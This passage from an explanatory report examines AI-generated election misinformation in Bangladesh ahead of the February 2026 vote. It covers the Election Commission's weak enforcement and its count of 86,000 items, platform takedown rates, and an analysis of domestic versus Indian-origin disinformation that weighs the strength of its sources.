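Enforcement was weak. In mid-January Prothom Alo found no report of action against anyone under the AI rules. A video of a fake soldier asking for votes was still online four days after the army had warned the public about such clips. The Commission did identify 86,000 pieces of AI-generated misinformation by 2 February, using a monitoring tool from the United Nations Development Programme, and it got fake accounts in the names of two commissioners closed within 24 hours, according to DigiBangla Tech's *EC Detects 86,000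 AI-Driven Misinformation Contents Ahead of February 12 Polls* (2026). The 86,000 figure is far above every other count, but officials did not explain how the tool recognised AI content or whether it counted reposts. On 4 February, eight days before the vote, the Commission told its returning officers to enforce the rules on registering campaign accounts and reporting online spending, according to BSS's *EC directs strict adherence to social media conduct rules for Nat’l Polls* (2026).

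In The Business Standard's *Is Bangladesh prepared for AI-generated info wars in upcoming elections?*, Shishir distinguished the government's legal response from what platforms do themselves, including "how quickly they will respond". The article also credited him with saying that Bangladesh had no comprehensive framework and needed government, journalists, technologists and human rights advocates to work together. Nearly the same sentences appear earlier in the article, among comments by another academic, so it is unclear who said them.

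Meta has required labels on AI-generated video since July 2024, and TikTok and YouTube also require disclosure. A senior official said in late January that platforms had removed about 29% of the content reported to them over the previous month, according to DigiBangla Tech's *NCA Flags Election Misinformation as Platforms Take Down 29% of Reported Content* (2026). The government published no details of its requests, so outsiders can't tell whether the platforms were slow to remove harmful posts or right to refuse bad requests. The EU EOM judged the platforms' response insufficient, but it also pointed out that the new election rules placed no duties on them and left enforcement to committees without the technical means to do it.

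### Falsehoods from inside and outside the country

Shishir also distinguished between internal and external disinformation. He told The Business Standard that internal disinformation comes from groups competing in the election, which sometimes appear to coordinate, while external disinformation comes from abroad. He warned that the two could seriously affect the election when they "reinforce each other". The article gives Awami League factions and parts of the Indian media and social media as examples, but in the reporter's words rather than in a quote from Shishir.

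Amnesty International's *Bangladesh* (2026) reported that some of the harmful content before the election came from outside the country, most of it from India. In the largest count, the Center for the Study of Organised Hate, an American think tank, tracked more than 700,000 posts on X that alleged a "Hindu genocide" in Bangladesh between August 2024 and January 2026. Its head said that over 90% of this content originated in India, according to Deutsche Welle's *'Flood' of disinformation ahead of Bangladesh election, mostly from India* (2026). The count is narrower than headlines about a "flood" suggest, because it covers one false story on one platform and starts long before the campaign. There was no evidence that the Indian government had organised the posts. India's foreign ministry said it had recorded recurring attacks on minorities by extremists. Bangladeshi police counted 645 incidents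 involving members of minorities in 2025 and attributed a sectarian motive to 12% of them.

The best-documented AI-generated voter videos were made in Bangladesh. All seven administrators of Uttorbongo Television were in the country, and the creators who spoke to Dismislab described themselves as party supporters or said they wanted an Islamic party in power. One acknowledged that the pages also earned money.

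Shishir's claim that the two kinds reinforce each other is plausible but untested. The Daily Star found that pages aligned with the Awami League exaggerated isolated incidents into widespread persecution of minorities and called for foreign intervention. The Indian accounts were spreading a similar story on X. To show reinforcement, researchers would have to trace particular posts across the border and find that they gained an audience by crossing it.
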